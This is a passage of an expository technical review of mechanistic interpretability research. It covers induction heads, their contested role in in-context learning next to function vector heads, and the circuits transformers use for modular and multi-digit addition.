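If models form induction heads because their training text repeats itself, text with too little repetition should produce none. Aoyama and colleagues tested how much repetition is needed by training 60 small models on artificial text. They varied how often tokens reappeared and how often a reappearing token was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of positions held a reappearing token, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens reappeared. It makes sense that a consistent continuation matters more than frequent reappearance, since copying the earlier continuation is only useful if it tends to recur. In a separate experiment on natural text, models that saw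 only 16 tokens at a time formed no induction heads.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) looked for the training texts responsible for an induction head's behaviour. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training text contributed to a result. The most influential texts were full of repeated structure. Many contained LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, or XML, a format that wraps data in recurring tags. Others were computer code, database rows, or junk such as "AczgAczgAczg" continuing for many lines.

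To test these estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Induction heads formed later when the models learned nothing from the most influential texts (at most 10% of the data) and earlier when those texts appeared twice. Doing the same with random texts made almost no difference. Artificial texts built on the same patterns raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% by the end of the training period studied. They didn't retrain two larger models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and only inspected the influential texts for them.

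Still, the heads don't depend on any particular set of texts. They eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential ones, and scores kept rising even when a model learned from only a random 5% of the texts in the critical period. The influential texts were also spread evenly through training, so the suddenness of the change can't come from a burst of repetitive data. This fits Singh and colleagues' explanation that several parts are learned steadily and produce a jump once they are strong enough to work together.

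### Spare heads and changing heads

Models usually form more induction heads than necessary. In the models that Singh and colleagues trained on characters and labels, all eight second-layer heads behaved somewhat like induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Ablating one head at a time is misleading here, as with the OR gate described earlier, because the remaining heads can compensate. When Singh and colleagues instead removed the other seven heads, the strongest alone reached 98% accuracy. The early layer was also redundant. Each of its three previous-token heads could support at least one of the strongest induction heads by itself, and there was no fixed one-to-one pairing.

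The extra heads seem to speed up training. Models with only one active head in the second layer still learned the task perfectly, whichever head it was, but took longer.

In larger models, the heads responsible for induction can also change during training. Xu examined about ten saved versions each of OLMoE and two other models with 1 billion parameters, Pythia and OLMo. Induction appeared early and stayed, but of all the heads that showed it either at first or at the end, only about a third showed it at both points. In OLMo, the set changed because new heads joined, while in Pythia and OLMoE some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern. OLMoE's top two early heads initially gave the right token about 160 times as much attention as an average position, but at most three times as much by the end.

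In Pythia, the heads that lost the induction pattern came to attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it was, and removing them no longer affected induction. The two that had been OLMoE's top induction heads came to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, as L3H15 does. When Xu removed one of them, L6H1, from the finished model, accuracy on the induction test fell by 3.1 percentage points, even though L6H1 no longer had the attention pattern of an induction head.

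## How models infer a rule from examples

Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable language model continues with "Cairo". An induction head can't produce this answer by copying, because "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt. At the last colon, the head attends to the tokens that followed the earlier colons, which makes "Athens" and "Beijing" more likely. Yet in 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models.

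### The 2022 hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models can also match approximately, so that if something similar to the current token occurred earlier, the head promotes something similar to what followed it. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the usual test with repeated random tokens but also performed more abstract tasks. One helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in an earlier version of the sentence whose translation should come next. Another worked on lines that paired two words and then gave a number for the type of pair. After "January bird", it attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which also paired a month with an animal, rather than the line with "grey bird". Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right positions.

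A handful of examples can make the hypothesis plausible, but they can't show how much of in-context learning such heads account for. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for a weak and a strong version of the claim:

| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
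| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablations. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their large models, so the case for the strong version there rests mostly on the heads and the ability appearing in the same short window of training. They also noted that large models have room for many other pairs of heads that work through composition. If all of these form in the same window, induction heads could be a minor part of what changed.

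### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different things. Olsson and colleagues used the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, also called the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 before induction heads formed and about 0.4 afterwards. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the actual 500th token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) the probability it gives the actual 50th. The other measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after reading a few examples of the task, such as the countries and capitals above. Most people in the field use "in-context learning" to mean this kind of learning from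 examples.

The 2022 results already showed signs that the token-loss difference need not track a model's ability to learn tasks from examples. After the window, the difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, though large models are far better at picking up tasks from examples. Ablating most heads other than induction heads even increased the difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this kind of damage makes a model worse at ordinary prediction, leaving more tokens that only the context can help it predict. Because the difference can increase when a model gets worse, it is an unreliable measure of ability.

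### Heads that carry the task

The main alternative to induction heads is a group called function vector heads, whose outputs make up a function vector. This internal vector encodes the task shown by the examples, such as "give the capital", rather than a particular answer. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) independently discovered such vectors. Adding one to the residual stream can make a model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

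In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", and replaced the head's output with its average from the intact prompts. They scored the head by how much this improved the model's prediction of the right answer. This is a form of denoising that uses an average instead of a value from a single run.

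Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But in most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score. An experiment that removes many heads with high induction scores will therefore also remove some that encode the task.

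For this reason, they ran the ablations in two ways, on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. First they removed the highest-scoring heads of one kind, even if those heads also scored highly as the other kind. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did, as earlier studies had found. Then they repeated the ablations but left in place any head that scored in the top 2% for the other kind. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

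The token-loss difference, by contrast, was affected more by removing induction heads than by removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger.

The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers in few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads only for where they attend in random text. They used different tasks to find the heads and to test them, which rules out the crudest form of circularity, but we would still expect function vector heads to matter more on few-shot tasks. The more informative result is that pure induction heads mattered no more than random heads. This suggests that the harm in earlier ablation studies came largely from heads that score high on both measures.

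Induction heads may still help a model recognise which answers are possible. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separated this from learning which answer goes with which input. In a task about film reviews, for example, recognition means knowing that the answer is "positive" or "negative", and learning means knowing which reviews are which. They scored heads in Llama-3 8B on both. For recognition, they measured how much of a head's output pointed in the directions of the possible labels, and for learning, how far it favoured the right label over the others. The average rank of the top 10% of induction heads was about the top 20% for recognition but only about the top 50% for learning, as it would be for heads picked at random. This fits the way induction works, because if every label follows a colon, a head that matches the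 last colon with the earlier ones attends to all the labels, right and wrong.

Some function vector heads may also begin as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Researchers would have to train a model without induction to find out whether it is a necessary step.

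### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to running that experiment. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text, one in the normal way and one with a method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. Under HAPAX, the prediction of a token doesn't count towards the training loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in the context. In the sequence K M P Q R K M, the second M doesn't count, because M followed K at the start. The second K does count, because K had never followed R. The model still processes every token, but training doesn't reward predictions that an induction head could have made by copying. Ordinary text is so repetitive that the rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

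The intervention greatly weakened copying. On a test with repeated random tokens, the HAPAX model's final accuracy was 66% lower in relative terms than the normal model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and there was no abrupt change during its training. A control showed that copying weakened because of which tokens were excluded rather than how many. Şahin and colleagues trained another model for 5,000 steps with the same number of excluded tokens, chosen at random. At that point, it scored 93.5% on the repetition test, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

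They then tested few-shot accuracy with five examples per prompt. Some tasks were extractive, with the answer in the question itself, such as picking the first of three words. Another 34 were abstractive, which means that the model has to supply the answer, as with "Cairo". Here are the overall results for the abstractive tasks and a few individual ones of both kinds:

| Task | Normal training | HAPAX |
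|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words (extractive) | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment, right label not among the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34, right answer not among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Scores fell on almost every extractive task, but the average for abstractive tasks hardly changed. Some of the abstractive tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can do well partly by copying it. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with examples that never contained the right answer. The normal model's score fell to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1%.

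That last comparison probably makes HAPAX look better than it is, because the training method can teach the model to avoid copying, beyond just not rewarding it. Whenever a token has occurred before and the next prediction still counts in training, the right continuation is always one that hasn't followed that token yet. There is some evidence that the model learned to avoid copying. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six suppressed the right token in the repetition test, compared with two in the normal model. Avoiding copying helps in a test where the right answer never appears among the examples. In the sentiment task, the HAPAX model did twice as well when the right label was missing from the examples as when it could appear there, which is hard to explain as better learning of the rule.

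The tasks on capitals and past tenses give clearer evidence. Their answers rarely appear among the examples, so excluding the cases where they do made almost no difference, and the HAPAX model did better than the normal model on both tasks. It also began to learn abstractive tasks at about the same time as the normal model. Strong induction heads and their abrupt formation therefore don't seem to be necessary for this kind of few-shot learning.

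Induction could still play a weaker role in few-shot learning, since the HAPAX model kept about a third of the normal model's accuracy at copying. Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that excluded near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It excluded 52.5% of tokens and cut repetition accuracy by 89%, but abstractive accuracy also fell, to 10.9%. Either few-shot learning needs some induction, or the stricter rule removed too much useful training signal, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The main results come from one training run of each kind, though two further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

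Function vector heads and concept induction heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and abstractive tasks still depended on the function vector heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy whole lexical units, such as words, where ordinary induction heads copy single tokens. If a name such as "Colosseum" is split into several tokens, an ordinary induction head has to copy it piece by piece, while a concept head can handle it as one item. Concept heads extend copying beyond the narrow definition of an induction head, but copying a larger unit still falls short of working out a rule.

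### Strengthening induction instead

In data-attribution experiments, Chen and colleagues changed the training data to strengthen or weaken induction heads, and in-context learning improved or worsened accordingly. They call this direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis, and it seems to contradict the HAPAX result. But in that experiment they measured in-context learning by token loss and didn't test few-shot accuracy. They compared the loss on the 500th token of Wikipedia text with the average loss on the first 50, in models with at most 160 million parameters.

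The comparison between the normal and HAPAX models depends on this choice. In the normal model, the token-loss difference rose suddenly, as it had in the 2022 study. In the HAPAX model it got worse over training, even though the two models ended up about equally good at abstractive tasks. When Şahin and colleagues computed the difference only for tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden rise in the normal model disappeared, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. Stronger induction makes later tokens easier to predict because text repeats itself, but that improvement is only weak evidence of how well a model does tasks like naming capitals.

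Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, measured few-shot accuracy. They mixed snippets of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller model sizes, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network than usual. Scores on 14 standard benchmarks barely changed. On 19 simpler tasks, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text. Extra training on copying evidently doesn't improve few-shot learning.

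One of their results looks more favourable to the hypothesis. When they ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer of the largest natural-text model, its score on the simpler tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. However, those tasks include choosing a word from a list, where copying helps directly. The ablation also didn't exclude heads that double as function vector heads, and excluding them is what changed Yin and Steinhardt's result.

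In models with a billion parameters or more, the hypothesis holds up reasonably well for the token-loss difference but poorly for few-shot tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt. This may well be different in the small attention-only models for which Olsson and colleagues had their best evidence.

### An unusual rule for sums

Identifying the heads that carry a task doesn't explain how a model infers the task from examples. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied this with prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". The examples suggest adding one to the true sum, which gives 7. Ordinary arithmetic gives 6, and copying an earlier answer gives 3 or 5. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, could learn the rule to some extent and did better with more examples. In that test, the right answer was never among the earlier answers, so the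 models can't have copied it.

Ye and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible in Gemma-2 9B, a model from Google. They compared the prompt with an ordinary one, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", and used path patching to trace the preference for 7 over 6 back from the output. They found three groups of heads, and they think the mechanism works like this:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers have already drafted the ordinary answer, 2.
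2. The next token turns out to be 3. Previous-token heads attend from the 3 back to the "=" and record the discrepancy at the position of the 3.
3. At the last "=", a group that Ye and colleagues call function induction heads attends to the earlier answers, 3 and 5. These heads pick up what the previous-token heads recorded and write "+1" into the residual stream.
4. In the last two layers, consolidation heads combine the information from these different sources into the final answer, 7.

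The third step has the best support. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model applied the off-by-one rule correctly 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the ordinary prompt, accuracy on the off-by-one rule fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. Ye and colleagues call this method ablation, but in the terms used earlier it is noising, since the replacement outputs come from a prompt full of correct sums. The result shows that the six heads carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts, but not that the model would return to ordinary addition if the heads were missing.

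Ye and colleagues tested the heads by adding their outputs to an unrelated prompt, such as "2=2, 3=", where the obvious answer is 3. Each head supplied a different piece of the rule. If the obvious answer is x, L39H7 raises the logit of x + 1, L24H9 lowers that of x, L28H6 lowers that of x − 1, and L32H1 raises those of all digits above x. Adding the outputs of nine heads together (the six plus three with weaker effects) had the effect of adding one. This is good evidence that the heads carry a rule that the model can apply to new numbers, because the prompt had nothing to do with addition.

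The same six heads matter for other tasks that involve a shift. Replacing their outputs lowered accuracy when the rule was to add two to each sum, move letters two places along the alphabet, or give the letter after the correct one in a multiple-choice question. In the last two cases the model still got some answers right, so other heads must contribute.

Addition in base 8 shows how limited the inferred rule can be. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41. In this test, the right answer is the ordinary sum, plus 2 if the last digits add up to 8 or more. Even with 32 examples, Gemma made the right correction in only about 15% of the cases that needed one, and it changed 7% of the ordinary sums that were already right. The heads can convey "add 2", but the model mostly failed to learn when to do so. Because many ordinary sums are also correct in base 8, an overall accuracy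 score would partly hide this failure.

### Working out what to add

In a simpler kind of prompt, such as "5→8, 1→4, 2→", the model only has to find the number k, here 3, and add it. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied these prompts in Llama-3-8B-instruct with values of k from 1 to 30. With five examples, the model was right 87% of the time.

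Hu and colleagues found the relevant heads by optimisation. They averaged each head's output over many prompts with the same k, multiplied it by a weight between 0 and 1, and added the total to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples, such as "2→". They then adjusted the weights to minimise

prediction error + 0.05 × sum of the weights

The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful heads towards zero. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 33 kept a weight above 0.2. Most of these seem to convey only the format, for instance that the answer should be a number. Three heads in the middle of the model (L13H6, L15H1 and L15H2) carry most of the information about k. When only these three were given outputs specific to k and the other 30 were given their average outputs over all values of k, the model still added the right number 79% of the time.

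In normal prompts with five examples, averaging out the three heads cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to three other heads from the group of 33 almost never had a noticeable effect. The three heads are clearly important, but the model must have other ways of passing on k, because it was still often right without them.

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so Hu and colleagues could also calculate how much each token contributed. Most of the information came from the answers in the examples. When the examples disagreed, as in "5→8, 1→6", each answer contributed its own difference, here 3 and 5. Earlier components therefore seem to compare each answer with the number before the arrow, and the three heads collect and combine the resulting differences.

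The contributions of different examples were mostly negatively correlated, so when one example contributed less, others tended to contribute more. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later examples compensate for errors in earlier ones, though a correlation alone can't establish that. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* describes a similar process for simple few-shot tasks more generally. Each example contributes a small signal about the task, and the model roughly sums these signals, giving more weight to examples that make the task clear than to ambiguous ones.

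In both addition studies, a few heads appear to read the earlier answers and pass on a rule, but these heads are in different parts of the network. In Llama-2 7B, Ye and colleagues found their function induction heads in layers 29 to 31, close to the output, whereas the function vector heads that Todd and colleagues found in the same model were all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads are a special case of function vector heads that act when a task has a second step. That would explain the difference in layers, since the off-by-one rule changes a sum the model has already computed, while in the simpler task the model can't compute anything until it has k.

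### Whether this is still induction

Function induction heads meet only half of the original definition of an induction head. They do prefix matching, since at the current "=" they attend to the tokens that followed earlier equals signs. But instead of copying those tokens, 3 and 5, they push the answer towards 7. Ye and colleagues describe ordinary induction as inferring a constant function, whose output is always the copied token, whereas these heads infer f(x) = x + 1.

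The heads also seem to be connected differently. The standard circuit relies on K-composition, but in Gemma, path patching traced the effect of the previous-token heads through the values of the function induction heads. This is V-composition, in which the earlier heads supply the content that the later heads pass on. K-composition could also be present without showing up in this test, because both prompts have their equals signs in the same places. A head that only helps to locate the earlier answers would do the same thing in both, so swapping its output would change nothing. Analysing the heads' QK and OV circuits could show whether they also use K-composition, but Ye and colleagues leave that to future work.

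So function induction shares an attention pattern with the original mechanism, and perhaps some of its circuitry, but the heads write something different. The word "induction" arguably suits them better than the heads first given the name, because in everyday use it means reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. It is unclear how general the mechanism is, because every task Ye and colleagues tried had some kind of shift as its second step, and none came from naturally occurring text.

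## How models add numbers and what heads contribute

Heads that infer "add one" or "add k" from examples rely on other parts of the model for ordinary addition. To add two numbers, a model has to bring them to the same position, which only attention heads can do, and then produce a result that depends on both. Heads are poorly suited to this second step because they output a weighted average of transformed vectors, and the token "15" isn't a blend of "7" and "8". This suggests that heads bring the numbers together and MLP layers do the calculation. Most of the evidence fits this, but in some small networks heads also do part of the calculation.

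### Adding by rotating angles

Researchers know most about modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a dial with ten hours, 7 + 8 is 5, the remainder when 15 is divided by 10. Each hour takes up 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5.

A network that uses this method stores each number as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. It can calculate the point for the sum with two identities:

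cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 7 the cosine and sine are −0.31 and −0.95, and for 8 they are 0.31 and −0.95. So

cos(x + y) = (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) ≈ −1

sin(x + y) = (−0.95)(0.31) + (−0.31)(−0.95) = 0

which is the point at 180°. The network then gives every possible answer c a score. If w is the angle per hour, the score is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

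The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. This last step is easy because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer and can be part of the output weights. The step before it is difficult because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

A single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly, so networks use several, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. Here are the scores for 7 + 8 on the ordinary dial and on one where each hour takes up 108°:

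| Answer | 36° per hour | 108° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The lead of the right answer grows from 0.19 to 1.50, because the two circles agree only on 5.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 neurons. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The angle method had already been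 forming gradually for thousands of passes, and the jump came as the network lost what it had memorised.

The finished network used five circles. The activity of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' outputs with the formulas, accuracy didn't change. The output weights read ten directions from the MLP layer, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Removing everything else from the layer's output halved the network's error, while removing only those ten directions made the network do worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. This evidence is unusually strong because the formulas can replace parts of the network.

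The heads and the MLP layer had less distinct roles here. All four heads moved the numbers to the "=" sign, where the network gives its answer, but two of them also did some of the multiplication, and the MLP layer completed it. A head can multiply because its output is an attention weight times a value. If the weight on one number varies with the other number, the output contains products of the two.

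### A method that needs less from attention

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can solve the same task without multiplication in its heads. They called the angle method the Clock algorithm. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. The second network's heads could only average the two numbers' points, but it still learned to add perfectly.

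On the ten-hour dial, the average of the points for 7 and 8 lies at 270°, near the edge of the circle. For 1 and 4, which also add up to 5, the average lies at 90°. All pairs with this sum have their midpoint on the same vertical line through the centre, and each other sum has a line of its own. The lines cut the circle into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm. The network now only has to double the midpoint's angle, since both 270° and 90° double to the position of 5. Absolute values are enough for that, because

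|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and an MLP layer can compute absolute values easily. The weakness is with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 2 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is that of 3 and 8, although the sums are 9 and 1. Additional circles help with such pairs.

The two methods predict different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They also trained networks with attention partway between fixed and normal, and found that networks tended to use the Clock when attention was stronger and the Pizza when layers were wider. So even for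 one simple task, the network's design affects how much of the calculation the heads do.

Many networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The neat mechanisms that researchers describe in detail may well be a minority of what networks learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others.

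A mechanism can also look messier than it is when researchers measure it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply on a dial turn multiplication into addition, which they again do by adding angles. On a dial of 11, for example, 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, so their product is 2⁷, which is 7. The networks seem to use nearly every possible frequency when the numbers are ordered by size, but only a few when they are ordered by these exponents.

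### Carrying in longer sums

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and with several digits it involves carrying. People start from the right, but a language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, before the digits to its right, where a carry might start. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three heads to add five-digit numbers in this left-to-right order.

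For each digit of the answer, the heads attend to three neighbouring columns. To get the thousands digit of 12,345 + 56,789, the network needs the following:

- One head handles the thousands column, where 2 + 6 gives 8.
- Another handles the hundreds column and distinguishes between a carry, a sum of exactly 9, and anything else. Here 3 + 7 produces a carry.
- The remaining head handles the tens column and records only whether there is a carry. This matters when the hundreds add up to 9.
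- The MLP layer combines the results and gives 9.

There are ten possible digit sums, three cases for the middle column and two for the last, so the MLP layer needs to produce answers for only 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think it has memorised them, but they didn't test this. In their tests of the heads, averaging out the head for the main column raised the error on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while averaging out either of the others raised it only to 0.08. This shows which column each head matters for, but not that the heads compute whether there is a carry. They could pass the two digits to the MLP layer, which would then compute it.

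The account also predicts where the network will fail. In 445 + 555, the carry starts in the ones column and passes through two columns that each add up to 9. The thousands digit depends on this carry, but the heads attend no further than the tens. The network was unreliable on such sums, although it could do 45 + 55, where the carry passes through only one column. A correct prediction about rare errors is good evidence because it didn't come from the examples that suggested the mechanism.

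### Fetching values before adding them

The clearest separation between fetching and calculating comes from Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*. They trained a small transformer on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=", on a dial of 59. It had two layers with one head each, and an MLP layer only in the second. The model works like this:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the letter just before it, so 17 receives the label "b". The final "=" attends to the two items to be added and records "b" and 19.
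2. In the second layer, the "=" attends to the number labelled "b", which is 17, and to 19 itself.
3. The head adds the transformed vectors for 17 and 19 to the residual stream at "=".
4. The MLP layer turns the total into the answer, 36.

The first two steps closely resemble the two-head induction circuit, but the second head passes the number it finds to a calculation instead of promoting it as the next token.

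To test whether the MLP layer does the addition, Exoo and colleagues bypassed the step that fetches the numbers. They put every pair of numbers through the second head's OV circuit, added the two output vectors, and fed the result directly to the MLP layer. The model gave the right answer for 99.94% of pairs. Probes could predict the model's answer only after the MLP layer. The vectors entering that layer were also almost the same whether a problem gave its numbers directly or through letters, so the same circuit does the addition in both cases.

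This reuse helps to explain how the model generalised. During training, Exoo and colleagues left out about 30% of number pairs in every form and kept some letters from appearing on one side of the plus sign. The model scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on letters in new positions. It first learned to add plain numbers, then to look up the values of letters, and only much later to do this reliably in positions it hadn't seen. The model is tiny and the task artificial, but the result shows that heads and an MLP layer can form two parts that work in new combinations.

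### When a head can do arithmetic alone

A head can increase a number by a fixed amount without help from an MLP layer, at least if the number is a point on a circle. Adding 1 on the ten-hour dial is a rotation by 36°:

cos(x + 36°) = 0.81 cos x − 0.59 sin x

The coefficients are constants, so an OV circuit can contain them. But adding two numbers that both vary requires multiplication, which an OV circuit can't do by itself.

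*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identified attention heads in language models that map an item in a familiar order to the next one. When such a head attends to "Monday", it promotes "Tuesday", and the same head can do this for numbers and months. These heads appeared in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. They rely on features that encode a number's remainder after division by ten, which fits the idea of a rotation but doesn't prove it. Successor heads are the best example of arithmetic by individual heads, though finding the next item is much simpler than adding two arbitrary numbers.

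### Helices in pretrained language models

Networks trained only to add might have little in common with models trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the angle method in three pretrained models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, answered 80.5% of these sums correctly.

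They propose that these models represent a number a by nine quantities:

a,  cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T),  for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with T = 2 encodes whether the number is even. The straight-line part increases with the number. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation a generalised helix. In 36 + 59, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324° on the circle for the last digit. These angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

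To test the representation, they replaced the vector of one number in a sum with a version rebuilt from these nine quantities and measured how much this raised the logit of the matching answer. The real vector raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a curve with nine quantities but no circles by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including integer division, so it is probably not the only way these models represent numbers.

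Kantamneni and Tegmark divide addition in GPT-J into stages. A few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. Patching 17 of the model's 448 heads had 80% of the effect of patching them all. Among the top 20 heads, 11 carry the original numbers, 5 pass the finished sum to the output, and 4 do both, so only those 4 might help with the addition itself. Patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers had 95% of the effect of patching them all, and MLP layers contributed much more directly to the answer than heads did.

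The evidence is better for the helix than for the rotation. A helix for a + b at the last token shows that the model represents the answer this way, but a model could produce the same helix by other methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the identity for cos(x + y), but they couldn't isolate that step. They also allow that the angle method may be only one of several that these models use at once.

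### Neurons that follow simple rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a less orderly account of some of the same models. It covers all four basic operations in Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Again, a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and later MLP layers produce the answer. A circuit of this kind accounted for 96% of Llama-3 8B's performance, by a measure based on the correct answer's logit. Probes could recover the answer with high accuracy only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards.

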